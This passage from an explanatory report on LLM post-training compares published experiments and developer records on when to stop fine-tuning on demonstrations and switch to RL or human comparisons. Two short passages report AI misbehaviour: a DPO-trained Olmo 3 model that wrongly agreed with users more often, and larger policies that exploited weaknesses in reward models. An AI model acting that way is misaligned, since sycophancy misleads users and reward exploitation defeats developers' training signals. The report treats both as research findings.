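With $\alpha=0.5$, every parameter moves halfway back to its pretrained value. The method then finds tokens for which the over-trained model's predictions had become far more certain than the pretrained model's. For each of these tokens, it finds the 1 per cent of neurons that contributed most to the prediction and resets them to their pretrained values.

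Averaging alone raised the final score from 14.9 to 17.0, matching the model with 2 passes, and the reset added another 0.5. This shows that RL can recover the performance lost to over-training. It doesn't show which change caused the problem, because averaging reduces both the parameter shifts and the overconfidence. The repaired model outperformed the model with 2 passes on subjects other than mathematics. On the mathematics tests, it finished at 19.7 and the model with 2 passes at 20.0, so a team that saved an earlier checkpoint could use that instead of repairing the model.

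The evidence from the biographies counts against overconfidence as a general cause. Between 3,000 and 4,000 steps of SFT, the model's entropy fell from 0.129 to 0.071, and RL worked no worse. The two findings could both hold if harm begins only at entropies below 0.071. The over-trained EvoLM's entropy was about a third of that, although entropies measured on such different tasks are hard to compare.

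### Choosing a checkpoint

Several of these experiments show that the checkpoint with the best score before RL can be the wrong one to start RL from. In EvoLM, 32 passes over the demonstrations led to a higher score before RL than 2 passes did, but a lower score after it. The repair nearly halved the over-trained model's score before RL but led to the best final result in the table.

Cheng and colleagues found an even larger mismatch. They trained one model directly on questions that combined two skills, and another on each skill separately. On questions with relationships that neither model had practised, the first scored 26 per cent and the second 22. After RL, the first scored 33 per cent and the second 51. When they used less of the combined data so that both models started with similar scores, the model trained directly gained almost nothing from RL, while the model trained on separate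 skills nearly doubled its score.

Validation loss is one alternative. Across datasets, Ding and colleagues found a correlation of −0.92 between the lowest validation loss and the highest estimated ceiling after RL. But larger datasets had both lower losses and higher ceilings, so the correlation mainly helps in choosing between datasets. It doesn't show that the checkpoint with the lowest loss is the best one within a run, and for a set of 102,000 easy problems, the highest ceiling came after the loss had begun to rise.

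Training loss is no easier to use as a fixed threshold. A loss of 0.002 was associated with weaker RL results in EvoLM, while the biography model did well at 0.0004. Loss depends on how predictable the demonstrations are, so a team cannot apply the biography study's 0.16 to another task.

Success over many samples is a practical estimate of coverage and is more directly connected to RL than single-attempt success. In Liu and colleagues' test with several attempts, the model trained for 2 passes solved 30.5 per cent of the problems at least once, against 27.0 per cent for the over-trained model. The 2-pass model was also the better starting point for RL, even though the over-trained model had the higher single-attempt score.

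In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested the measure with simple operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, so 52341 becomes 23415. The other adds three to the first digit, so 52341 becomes 82341. Three small models learned each operation separately, and some then received demonstrations that combined the two. Each cell in the table shows the share of new combined problems that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts before RL, followed by its single-attempt success rate after RL.

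| Combined demonstrations | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 48% |
| 100 | 18%, then 45% | 7%, then 31% | 63%, then 98% |
| 300 | 89%, then 99% | 53%, then 87% | 99%, then 99% |

All the models in the first row could carry out each operation almost perfectly, but the two Qwen models never combined the operations correctly and learned nothing from RL. A hundred demonstrations of the right kind made RL useful, which suggests that teams should check what their demonstrations leave out before training longer on them.

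Gemma is the exception, since it improved greatly from an apparent success rate of zero. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 RL training prompts at least once in 64 attempts. These rare successes were enough for RL to begin, but the test on new problems had not detected them. A team that uses this signal should measure it on the prompts that RL will use.

Qu also reports that Kang and colleagues, in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), found that high SFT scores can accompany worse results after RL. Success over a large number of samples and loss on held-out data were much better predictors of post-RL results.

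A short trial of RL from each checkpoint can also mislead, though it seems like a safer test. In the screen-navigation study, the model trained for one pass over the demonstrations started behind and later overtook the others, so someone choosing after a short trial would have rejected it.

### Why the findings conflict

How many times the model trains on the same demonstrations explains part of the disagreement. RL's gains collapsed when Ding and colleagues continued SFT on the 102,000 easy problems for about 31 passes, close to the 32 passes that harmed performance in EvoLM. With 889,000 solutions, they found no clear harm after almost eight passes. With 1,000 solutions, the estimated ceiling was highest after one pass and fell by about a point over the next four.

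Training too long on the same demonstrations is a different problem from having too many of them. The table shows the highest ceiling Ding and colleagues estimated for each dataset size.

| Solutions | Highest estimated ceiling |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 77.3 |
| 102,000 | 79.7 |
| 220,000 | 82.6 |
| 440,000 | 82.8 |
| 889,000 | 84.0 |

The best score kept rising as demonstrations were added, so signs of over-training may mean that the model needs new demonstrations and are not in themselves a reason to stop collecting them. But the last doubling added only 1.2 points, so more demonstrations may not be worth the cost.

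The task probably matters too. The biography model had to memorise facts about people, so a very low loss meant it had learned what it needed. Memorising the wording of a mathematics solution is less useful. But the screen-navigation model also had to memorise a map, and it did best after a single pass. This may be because its SFT data included complete routes, and Cheng and colleagues found that SFT on complete solutions left RL little to add. Neither study tested this explanation.

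Model size does not explain the conflict. The screen-navigation study and the main mathematics experiments reached different conclusions even though both used Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, and the recommendation to wait for stable SFT held in mathematics at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Pretraining seems more important. RL alone raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 46.7 to about 72, but raised that of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters only from 2.1 to 3.0. Llama needed long SFT before RL could improve it much, and its best final score was 70.4 when RL started from a stable SFT checkpoint and 65.5 when it started from an earlier one.

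How long to continue SFT depends partly on the length of RL, because an early checkpoint has more to improve during RL. In the fitted curves for the 889,000 solutions, the checkpoint from 360 steps reaches about 76 after $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations of RL, and the one from 7,200 steps reaches about 79. That gap is more than twice the gap between their ceilings. A team that can do only a short RL run therefore has more reason to continue SFT. But the length of RL cannot explain why the over-trained EvoLM model started ahead and finished behind.

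The RL algorithm may be just as important. In *SignalReasoner*, Sun (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on wireless-engineering problems, with and without one pass of SFT. With GRPO, SFT barely changed the final score (34.4 per cent with it, 34.5 without). With GMPO, a variant designed to limit the influence of extreme tokens, SFT raised the score from 34.6 to 39.1 per cent.

Ding and colleagues also saw GRPO collapse when it started from a late SFT checkpoint on their largest dataset, while a version that skips groups whose answers are all right or all wrong kept improving. They used this kind of filtering in their main experiments, whereas the EvoLM and screen-navigation studies used forms of GRPO. Some of the apparent damage from long SFT may therefore come from using an RL method that works poorly when the starting model is confident. The biography study also used GRPO and found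 no harm, so the algorithm is not the only factor.

### Which lessons apply to learned rewards

Ding and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to human-written demonstrations, or to creative writing and other tasks without checkable answers. Their larger datasets are also far bigger than most teams could pay people to write. At the book labellers' pace, writing 889,000 demonstrations would take about 96,000 hours. Many human-written datasets are closer in size to their set of 1,000 solutions, for which one pass was enough.

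Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings of their SFT model kept improving after validation loss had begun to rise, which suggests training longer on demonstrations. But they were rating the model before RL, and the best SFT model may not be the best starting point for RL.

Overconfidence could do more damage when training includes a drift penalty, as DPO and most RL on learned rewards do. With this penalty, a good answer needs a higher reward than a worse one to become as likely, and the necessary difference in reward grows with the odds against the good answer. If more SFT on flawed demonstrations raises those odds from 9:1 to 999:1, the difference roughly triples. Ding and colleagues trained without this penalty, which may be one reason long SFT did little harm in their experiments. If over-training makes a model's answers alike, labellers also have less to compare.

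Other differences favour a later switch. An early checkpoint depends on RL for more of its final quality. In Ding and colleagues' largest experiment, RL had to add about 13 points to the checkpoint from 360 steps and about 7 to the one from 7,200. A program that checks answers stays accurate however much RL changes the policy, but overoptimizing a learned reward could stop the early checkpoint from improving before it catches up.

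Rare successes are also much more expensive to find with human labels. Gemma's successes came from 128,000 attempts, which a program could check at almost no cost. People would need more than 1,900 hours to judge those attempts in pairs, at 1.8 minutes a comparison. A success rate high enough for RL with a verifiable reward may be far too low for a team that pays for each judgement.

A team with a reward model can run the checkpoint test on its own task without buying more demonstrations, by starting RL from several saved SFT checkpoints and asking labellers to compare the final models. The main difficulty is that a reward model tends to be most accurate on answers like those it was trained on. If all its training comparisons came from one checkpoint's outputs, the test would favour that checkpoint, so the team should collect some from each.

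## What developers of deployed models did

Developers of deployed models seldom publish experiments on when to switch from demonstrations to comparisons. But their technical reports often record how much data they collected and the order in which they used it, and occasionally give their reasons for switching.

### InstructGPT and Llama 2

For InstructGPT, released in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers write demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rank sampled answers to about 33,000. Each ranked prompt had four to nine answers, so the rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million overlapping pairs. Most of the ranked answers came from SFT models, and some from models already trained with RL. The team gave no reason for stopping at 13,000 demonstrations.

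*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) explains why Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. Meta started SFT on public instruction data and found that much of it lacked variety and quality, especially for conversation. Setting aside millions of these examples and using a much smaller number from its own vendors notably improved the results.

To check the quality of this data, the team compared the human responses in 180 examples with samples from the SFT model by hand. They were surprised to find that the model's responses were "often competitive" with the human ones, and concluded that they could move labelling effort from demonstrations to comparisons.

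Labellers then made 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. For each comparison, a labeller wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model and marked how much better the chosen one was. At the book labellers' pace, the demonstrations would have taken about 3,000 hours and the comparisons about 42,500, although judging long conversations differs from judging short summaries.

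Many of Touvron and colleagues' team originally favoured demonstrations, because a written answer gives a denser signal than a choice. They changed their minds partly because even skilled labellers write very differently from one another, and SFT teaches the model their worst answers along with their best. People vary less when they compare two answers, so a reward model quickly learns to give the worst ones low scores. The researchers also argue that a model trained on demonstrations is limited by the skill of the best writers, while people can usefully judge answers they could not have written.

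It is less clear whether Meta needed 1.4 million comparisons. The reward models were still becoming more accurate as data arrived, which the team took as a sign that more would help. But under the law Aouad and colleagues proposed, going from 100,000 comparisons to 1.4 million increases the gain over the starting policy by only about 11 per cent, even if the developer lets the model drift far from that policy. On Meta's test set, the final helpfulness reward model correctly predicted labellers' choices 63 per cent of the time, with 81 per cent accuracy when one response was significantly better and 55 per cent when the two were nearly equal.

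To keep the data current, the team collected new comparisons on the latest model before each round of tuning. The total therefore covers several successive policies and overstates how many comparisons any one of them needed.

### Parity as a switching rule

Meta's reasoning suggests a simple rule, which is to stop collecting demonstrations once labellers no longer prefer their own responses to the model's. Let $w(n)$ be the share of prompts on which they prefer the human response to that of a model trained on $n$ demonstrations, with ties split evenly. A team that follows the rule switches when

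$$w(n)\le\tfrac12$$

The rate at which human responses beat the model's is a measure of how much the model can still learn by imitation. If SFT reproduced the writers perfectly, human and model responses would come from the same distribution and each would win half the time. A human win rate well above one half means that the model still writes worse than the writers. At one half, more demonstrations of the same quality are unlikely to raise the model's average quality much. The model may still differ from the writers, because it can tie with them by being more fluent and less accurate.

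A model matches the quality of careless demonstration writers sooner than that of careful ones. Touvron and colleagues found that demonstrations from different vendors could lead to markedly different models. If a model has matched a poor vendor's writers, the team may do better to hire a good vendor than to switch to comparisons.

Small samples are another weakness. Meta's check was an informal reading that did not measure a win rate. Even in a blind test, a tie over 180 prompts would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. If a type of prompt makes up 1 per cent of use, a random sample of 180 has a 16 per cent chance of containing none, and usually contains only one or two.

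An average win rate can hide prompts on which people still write much better answers than the model. Suppose the model beats the human-written answer on 60 per cent of ordinary prompts, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and on 10 per cent of hard ones. It wins 55 per cent overall, so the team would switch to comparisons, even though demonstrations for the hard prompts may be well worth buying.

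The Llama 2 team collected 1,000 demonstrations about specific dates to address a particular gap, with questions such as how long ago Barack Obama became president. After manually testing dozens of examples, they found that the model could reliably organise its knowledge in time. A team that stopped writing demonstrations altogether because the model matched human writers on average would miss opportunities like this. On hard prompts, the model may also appear to match human writers before it does, because labellers can miss errors in fluent answers.

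More importantly, $w(n)$ doesn't account for the price of a label or what comparisons would achieve. Money can be better spent on comparisons long before the model reaches parity. In the Reddit project, SFT alone left even a large model short of parity with the posters, so a team following the rule would have kept collecting summaries. But training on comparisons took a much smaller model well past parity.

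Switching to comparisons can also be a mistake. A team may reach parity with only enough money left for a few hundred comparisons, which on some tasks is too few to train a useful reward model. It might gain more from a few expert demonstrations.

Parity is therefore more useful as the latest point at which to stop buying routine demonstrations, judged separately for each type of prompt. After that point, paying the same writers for more of these demonstrations makes little sense, regardless of how useful comparisons are.

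### Collecting both kinds at once

Meta continued supervised fine-tuning after it stopped commissioning general demonstrations. The team trained five successive versions of the chat model after the first SFT model, using only rejection sampling for the first four. In this method, the model generates several answers to each prompt, and the team trains on the one the reward model scores highest, as if a person had written it. For the last version, the team added RL with PPO, a standard algorithm.

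Rejection sampling converts comparisons into new SFT data, so the 27,540 human demonstrations were only part of what the model learned to imitate. The smaller Llama 2 models learned from the best answers of the 70-billion-parameter model instead of sampling their own.

When the team trained the third version only on selected outputs from the second, it was worse at writing rhyming lines than earlier versions. The researchers then included the best outputs from all previous versions, which they say effectively solved the problem. Keeping old demonstrations, including those written by a model, can preserve abilities that newer data covers poorly.

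At the Chinese company Baichuan, the choice between the two kinds of label could come up again for every prompt. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report*, describe a process with these steps:

1. The company's three strongest models supply five responses to a prompt, and a filter removes those that are too similar.
2. An AI judge scores the responses. The team drops prompts on which every response scores well or all the scores are close.
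3. Labellers rank the remaining responses, score them for helpfulness, fluency and safety, and mark any errors.
4. If even the best response falls short of the required standard, a labeller edits it.

An edited response can serve as both a demonstration and the preferred half of a comparison with the original. Labellers write only where the models have failed, which avoids the main weakness of an average parity test. A team could also use the share of prompts that need editing to see where its model still needs demonstrations. Editing is probably faster than writing from scratch, but a labeller who starts from a poor answer may keep its basic approach when a different one would be better.

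Baichuan also found ways to avoid asking labellers to write. Lin and colleagues considered it unrealistic and uneconomical to expect labellers to write good responses every time for tasks that call for expertise or creativity, so they collected well-written texts from public sources and had a model create a suitable prompt for each. For some mathematics and reasoning problems with known answers, they found the AI judge good enough to replace labellers entirely.

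A reward model can even help select the demonstrations for the first stage of training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes sampling several replies to each chat prompt from another company's model, GLM-5, and using a reward model to choose one for SFT. A team that works this way needs some form of comparison before it has its demonstrations.

### Demonstrations written by stronger models

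In recent reports from open developers, stronger models write most of the demonstrations. NVIDIA used more than 18 million examples for SFT in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), including mathematics, coding and science answers written by models such as GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, models wrote about 3.7 million mathematics solutions and 3.5 million solutions to competitive programming problems. People working at the book labellers' pace would need about 780,000 hours to write that many solutions.

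The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data. Its paper *Olmo 3* (2025) describes SFT, followed by DPO and then RL with verifiable rewards. The datasets released for the Instruct version contain 2,152,112 SFT examples and 259,922 comparisons, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026).

The table sets these figures beside the earlier ones.

| Model | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Order of training | Reason given for amount or order |
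|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 13,000, by labellers | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts, by labellers | SFT, then RL on a learned reward | None |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540, by labellers | 1,418,091, by labellers | SFT, then five rounds using learned rewards | The model's answers were often competitive with human ones |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | 2,152,112 | 259,922, chosen by rules or models | SFT, DPO, then RL with verifiable rewards | In the reasoning version, RL gained more after DPO than directly after SFT |
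| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | Over 18 million, largely by models | Public human choices and synthetic safety data | SFT, verifiable rewards, learned reward, verifiable rewards | Each SFT dataset was about as large as its task needed when trained alone |

Llama 2 had 51 comparisons for every demonstration, while Olmo 3 Instruct had eight demonstrations for every comparison. Millions of demonstrations written by a model can cost less than thousands written by people, so a developer can keep adding them even when each one helps very little. The reversal therefore does not mean that demonstrations have become more useful than comparisons.

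Of these developers, NVIDIA came closest to a general stopping rule in explaining the size of its SFT datasets. The team estimated how much data each task needed to reach its best performance when trained alone, and used these estimates to set the mixture. This method finds the point where more SFT data stops helping, but not the point where RL or comparisons would have helped more. It also does not account for transfer between tasks.

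The team tested whether RL was worth adding by comparing a model that had RL after about three passes of SFT with one that had about five passes and no RL. The RL model did as well or better in every domain, even after fairly short training. This supports moving to RL before SFT has fully converged. However, the team did not show results for RL from the five-pass checkpoint, so the comparison doesn't show which checkpoint was the better starting point for RL, which is the question checkpoint studies address.

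How soon demonstrations stop helping also depends on the model that generated them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) reports that when DeepSeek V4 Pro generated most of the reasoning examples for an earlier model, performance largely levelled off after one pass. Nemotron 3.5 Super, whose reasoning examples came mainly from Kimi K3, kept improving over several passes. The researchers suspect that Kimi K3 reasons more concisely, so a smaller model needs to see each example more often. A stopping point measured on one model's demonstrations may therefore be wrong for another's.

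According to the same report, very long SFT can reduce how much a model later gains from RL. NVIDIA responded by adding a stage before SFT, in which Nemotron 3.5 Super trained on 65 billion tokens. Most of this was natural software-engineering data, such as code repositories and bug reports, and only a tenth was records of AI agents at work. NVIDIA wanted to teach the model about the field first and shape its behaviour in later stages. With the added stage, the model's success rate after the same SFT rose from 6.4 to 10.4 per cent on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks. Ordinary text can apparently provide some of what a team might seek from more demonstrations.

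Demonstrations can also be useful after RL. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist models and merged their skills into one student by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and a specialist scores each token by the probability it would have given that token. These scores are of little use if the student's answers rarely resemble the specialist's. So before distillation, the team gave the student a small amount of SFT on the specialists' training data, even though it had already been through RL.

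| Test | Before distillation | Distillation alone | SFT, then distillation | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 35.3 | 46.7 | 49.5 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 31.0 | 33.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 |
| HLE (difficult academic questions) | 25.6 | 26.3 | 26.7 | 32.1 |

The late demonstrations made a large difference in office work and search, and almost none on academic questions. Coverage can explain the first two results. NVIDIA suggests that the academic specialist had gained abilities from much larger SFT and RL runs, and that a brief warm-up could not pass those abilities on.

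The academic specialist also shows why a developer might switch at different times in different subjects. The team started with a model already trained with RL and gave it another 40 billion tokens of SFT, mostly on science, mathematics and coding. The results in those subjects were so strong that the team aimed the next stage of RL at humanities and sociology. Scores then rose significantly in every domain, so RL on other subjects still improved those where the model was already strong after SFT.

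### What has replaced human comparisons

In mathematics, programming and tool use, developers now rely heavily on verifiable rewards. Nemotron 3 Nano was trained on roughly 350,000 such tasks. A program could check most of them, but some needed an AI judge. Before RL, the team removed every task that the SFT model solved on all its attempts. It then moved gradually from easier tasks to harder ones. The SFT model's success rate on each task is a more precise signal than overall parity, because it shows which prompts the model can still learn from.

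For requests with no single right answer, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual method, in which an AI judge assesses each criterion separately and a formula combines the results into one reward. The criteria for a letter of complaint might be that it states the problem, requests a specific remedy and stays polite. A person can write the rubric once and the judge can apply it to thousands of answers, but the quality of the reward is limited by the quality of the criteria and the judge.

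In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek describes abandoning the usual reward model, which needs extensive human labelling. Its specialist models still go through SFT before RL. On tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself grades answers against rubrics, and RL trains it to judge as well as to answer. DeepSeek reports better results with "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but that could mean a few hundred labels or tens of thousands, so it doesn't give other teams a number to aim for.

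According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), about 125,000 of the comparisons in Olmo 3 Instruct's DPO stage follow the delta-learning rule, which assumes that a stronger model's response is better than a weaker one's. GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000, and the last 10,000 are synthetic conversations. The paper also reports that after DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly agreed with users more than twice as often as before, and later RL did not remove this behavior. Training only on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 caused less of it than training only on the pairs made by rule. Comparisons that are easy to produce may make an early switch practical but also teach the model behavior that its developers did not intend.

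NVIDIA still uses human comparisons, but it uses them to train a reward model that makes many more. For Nemotron 3 Nano, the company trained this model on two public collections of human choices and a synthetic set about safety. The reward model generates reasoning about two responses before scoring them. At every RL step, the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 128 prompts, and the reward model compared each response with the next, and the last with the first. People working at the book labellers' pace would need about 61 hours to make the 2,048 comparisons in each step.

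A fixed set of human comparisons may become inadequate as the policy improves. While developing Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA noticed that larger policies were better at exploiting weaknesses in smaller reward models. It therefore trained a larger reward model on more data, and this model could also follow written principles. After each round of RL, the researchers looked for weaknesses and collected new data to address them. They could change the principles without retraining the reward model, which reduces the need for new comparisons when priorities change. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA averaged scores on separate rubrics but also added newly collected preference data, so rubrics had not replaced comparisons.

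Developers also disagree about where comparisons belong in the sequence. Olmo 3 used them before verifiable rewards, and Nemotron 3 Nano used them between two stages of verifiable rewards. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA put them after all the verifiable stages to improve the overall quality of interaction. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, it used both kinds of reward together, then trained a specialist mainly on preferences. NVIDIA used at least three arrangements in less than a year. Some of the reasons were practical. For example, Nemotron 3 Super had a separate stage for software engineering because those attempts took much longer to generate than the others.

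According to Lambert, developers now use people mainly to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do, in addition to making comparisons. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) ran RL on each of five sets of expert-built tasks, with no further SFT. Scores rose by 4.5 to 13.8 percentage points on 12 main benchmarks. Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which sells such data and built four of the benchmarks. Their results suggest that, for a capable model, an expert's next hour may be better spent building a task than writing an answer or comparing two. The experiment doesn't show that a team can do without demonstrations, because NVIDIA's model had already been through extensive SFT.

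### Why the records cannot show the best time to switch

A developer's report describes only the path the team took. Judging whether Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at the right time would require results from models trained on 10,000 or 50,000 demonstrations, with spending on comparisons adjusted to keep the total budget the same. Llama 2 was successful, but it might have been equally good with half the demonstrations, or better with twice as many.

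Comparing developers does not show when to switch, because InstructGPT and Llama 2 differed in their pretrained models, labellers, prompts and training methods as well as in how many demonstrations and comparisons they used. Published reports are also selective, because a team whose early switch produced a poor model may never release or describe it.

The experiments in these reports usually test whether a stage helps, not how large it should be. Olmo 3's reasoning models gained more from RL when DPO came first, which is a good reason to include DPO but doesn't show whether the number of comparisons was too large or too small. NVIDIA acknowledges a similar limit for Nemotron 3 Ultra. It lacked the time and resources to systematically test two alternatives, which were to give the specialists and the student a shared SFT stage or to have the specialists write SFT data for the student before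 RL.

Practical constraints can also determine how much data a team uses. NVIDIA trained its reward model on the part of one public dataset that was licensed for commercial use. Lambert describes how comparisons can keep arriving under a vendor contract after a team has lost confidence in the model that generates the responses. Teams also discard some labels, so a reported total can differ from both the amount bought and the amount that improved the model.

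Many developers don't publish any of these numbers. Lambert says that the balance between human and AI comparisons used to train the latest models is unknown, and that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Without those records, outsiders cannot tell what the labels cost or how much each additional batch contributed.
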